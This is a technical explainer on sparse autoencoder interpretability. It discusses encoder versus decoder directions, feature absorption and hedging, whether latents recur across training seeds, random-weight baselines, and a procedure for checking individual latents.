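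No general rule can decide whether a latent's firing strength or the activation's dot product with its decoder column is the better detector. The encoder row can correct for interference from other features, which favors firing strength, but absorption can make the latent miss its feature. In the toy example, the activation p + c gives the parent's latent a firing strength of 0, while the activation's dot product with the latent's decoder column p is 1. If p means "starts with S" and c means "short", the feature is present and the latent misses it. If p and p + c are instead two separate features that overlap, the feature p is absent and the decoder column gives a false alarm. The weights and the activation are the same in both cases, so they can't show which detector is right.

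The decoder column is the natural choice for steering, because it is the vector the SAE adds when the latent fires. Steering with the parent's encoder row p − c would strengthen the parent but also suppress the child. Decoder columns can also contain unwanted directions. The child's column is p + c, so steering towards "short" would also push the model towards other words starting with S.

Absorption also affects attempts to remove a concept. Setting the parent's latent to zero on the word "short" changes nothing, because the latent is already at zero. The parent's direction remains in the reconstruction as part of the child's decoder column.

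### Does a direction that recurs have to be real?

In 2023, Huben speculated that latents that recur across separately trained SAEs might be the "real" features.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the same latents recur across random seeds. They trained two SAEs of 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same counterpart in the other SAE, with cosines of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE.

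The paper does not report how often the encoder and decoder matchings coincide. The rate is at least 42% for the Pythia pair, because the two matchings coincide for every shared latent. Where they gave a latent different counterparts, both cosine similarities were usually low. So a latent whose decoder column recurs in the other autoencoder tends to have an encoder row that recurs too.

Two SAEs trained from different seeds could learn the same encoder row and decoder column for a latent, even if that row and column are 40° apart. We would expect this angle to recur across seeds if it is a response to the data, but to differ if it is noise left over from initialisation.

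Anyone with two such SAEs can check this by comparing, for each shared latent, the part of the encoder row that is perpendicular to the decoder column across the two runs. Suppose the decoder columns are identical and every encoder–decoder cosine is 0.57, the mean in the text-embedding SAE. If the perpendicular parts were unrelated, the encoder rows would have a cosine of only 0.57² = 0.32. To reach the cut-off of 0.7, the perpendicular parts would need a cosine of about 0.56. So if shared latents have encoder–decoder cosines this low, much of their tilt must be reproducible.

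A latent that does not recur in another run can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test, although the latent's cosine similarity with its counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. On average, though, latents shared by more runs were easier to interpret.

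A direction that recurs across seeds can still be wrong. When an SAE has too few latents, or too few active at once, mixing correlated features lowers the loss, so every seed may learn the same mixture. In the toy data, the encoder and decoder could also agree on that mixture. Hedging occurs when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features and those features are correlated. Chanin and colleagues consider it almost certain that SAEs for language models meet both conditions. Good reconstruction would not rule out mixtures, because they can lower the error, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found.

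Similar starting points can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped another group match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

Low agreement may mean only that training stopped too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the agreement between decoder columns from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at an average highest cosine of 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. High agreement early in training can also be temporary. Restarting dead latents raised the agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of runs without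 restarts.

### Random encoders and decoders

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE performs when one of its two matrices learns little or nothing. In one version, they froze the decoder at its random initial values and trained the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder's directions and trained the decoder and the firing thresholds. In the version described earlier, each decoder column could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial value. They trained all versions on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

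| Test | Fully trained | Decoder near its random start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Finding a concept with one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

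For the interpretability test, one language model described each latent based on the texts that activated it most strongly, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. Half of the 100 texts activated it, so guessing would score 0.5. The editing test checked whether transferring latent values between inputs such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" changed one fact about the city while leaving others the same.

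Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their main interpretability comparison, 0.87 against 0.90, uses the version in which decoder columns stay near their random starts. This is weaker evidence against the learned directions than it may appear, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a column to turn by up to 37°, so it could still have a substantial learned component.

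The interpretability test also depends only on when a latent fires. In that version the encoder could train freely, so it could learn meaningful firing patterns regardless of the decoder columns. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant control for this test, and with the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The single-latent test separates trained from frozen SAEs less clearly, since even the SAE with a frozen encoder scored within 0.05 of the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

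Their main results do not include encoder–decoder cosines. The cosines in a frozen-decoder SAE would be a useful baseline for those in an SAE with a trained decoder, because the early gradient equations imply that an encoder row moves towards Cv even if the decoder column v is frozen at a random direction. When C is close to the identity, the row should become nearly parallel to the column, so a high cosine could arise even if the decoder had learned nothing about the model.

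### How to check a latent

A published feature dictionary can include each latent's encoder and decoder vectors, the cosine between them, the latent's bias or threshold, and its firing frequency. A user who has only the decoder vectors cannot work out when a latent fires or tell whether its two vectors disagree.

For a latent with a low cosine, the firing frequency is the first thing to check, because dead and very rare latents often have cosines that reflect their initialisation or incomplete training. If the latent fires regularly, the next step is to compare the inputs that each vector selects:

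1. Rank a large sample of tokens by how strongly the latent fires on them.
2. Rank the same tokens by the dot product of their activations with the decoder column.
3. Read the tokens near the top of the decoder's ranking on which the latent does not fire, and note which other latents fire there.

| What the check finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The latent almost never fires | Dead or barely trained latent |
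| Both rankings select nearly the same tokens | Mismatch mostly in directions that the activations hardly use |
| The decoder also selects tokens that lack the concept | Overlap with other features, which the encoder corrects for |
| The decoder also selects tokens that have the concept, and a more specific latent fires on them | Absorption |

For the "starts with S" latent, finding "short" among the tokens that only the decoder selects would suggest absorption, while finding words that start with other letters would suggest overlap. Only the top of the decoder's ranking is informative, because the ranking has no threshold and no correction for other features, so its lower part will contain many unrelated tokens.

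These comparisons do not detect hedging, in which the encoder and decoder vectors both tilt towards the same wrong direction and select similar tokens. For a latent whose encoder and decoder have a high cosine similarity, training additional SAEs with more latents or a different L0 is more useful. If the latent's closest counterpart in those SAEs points in a clearly different direction, the original direction may be a mixture of features.
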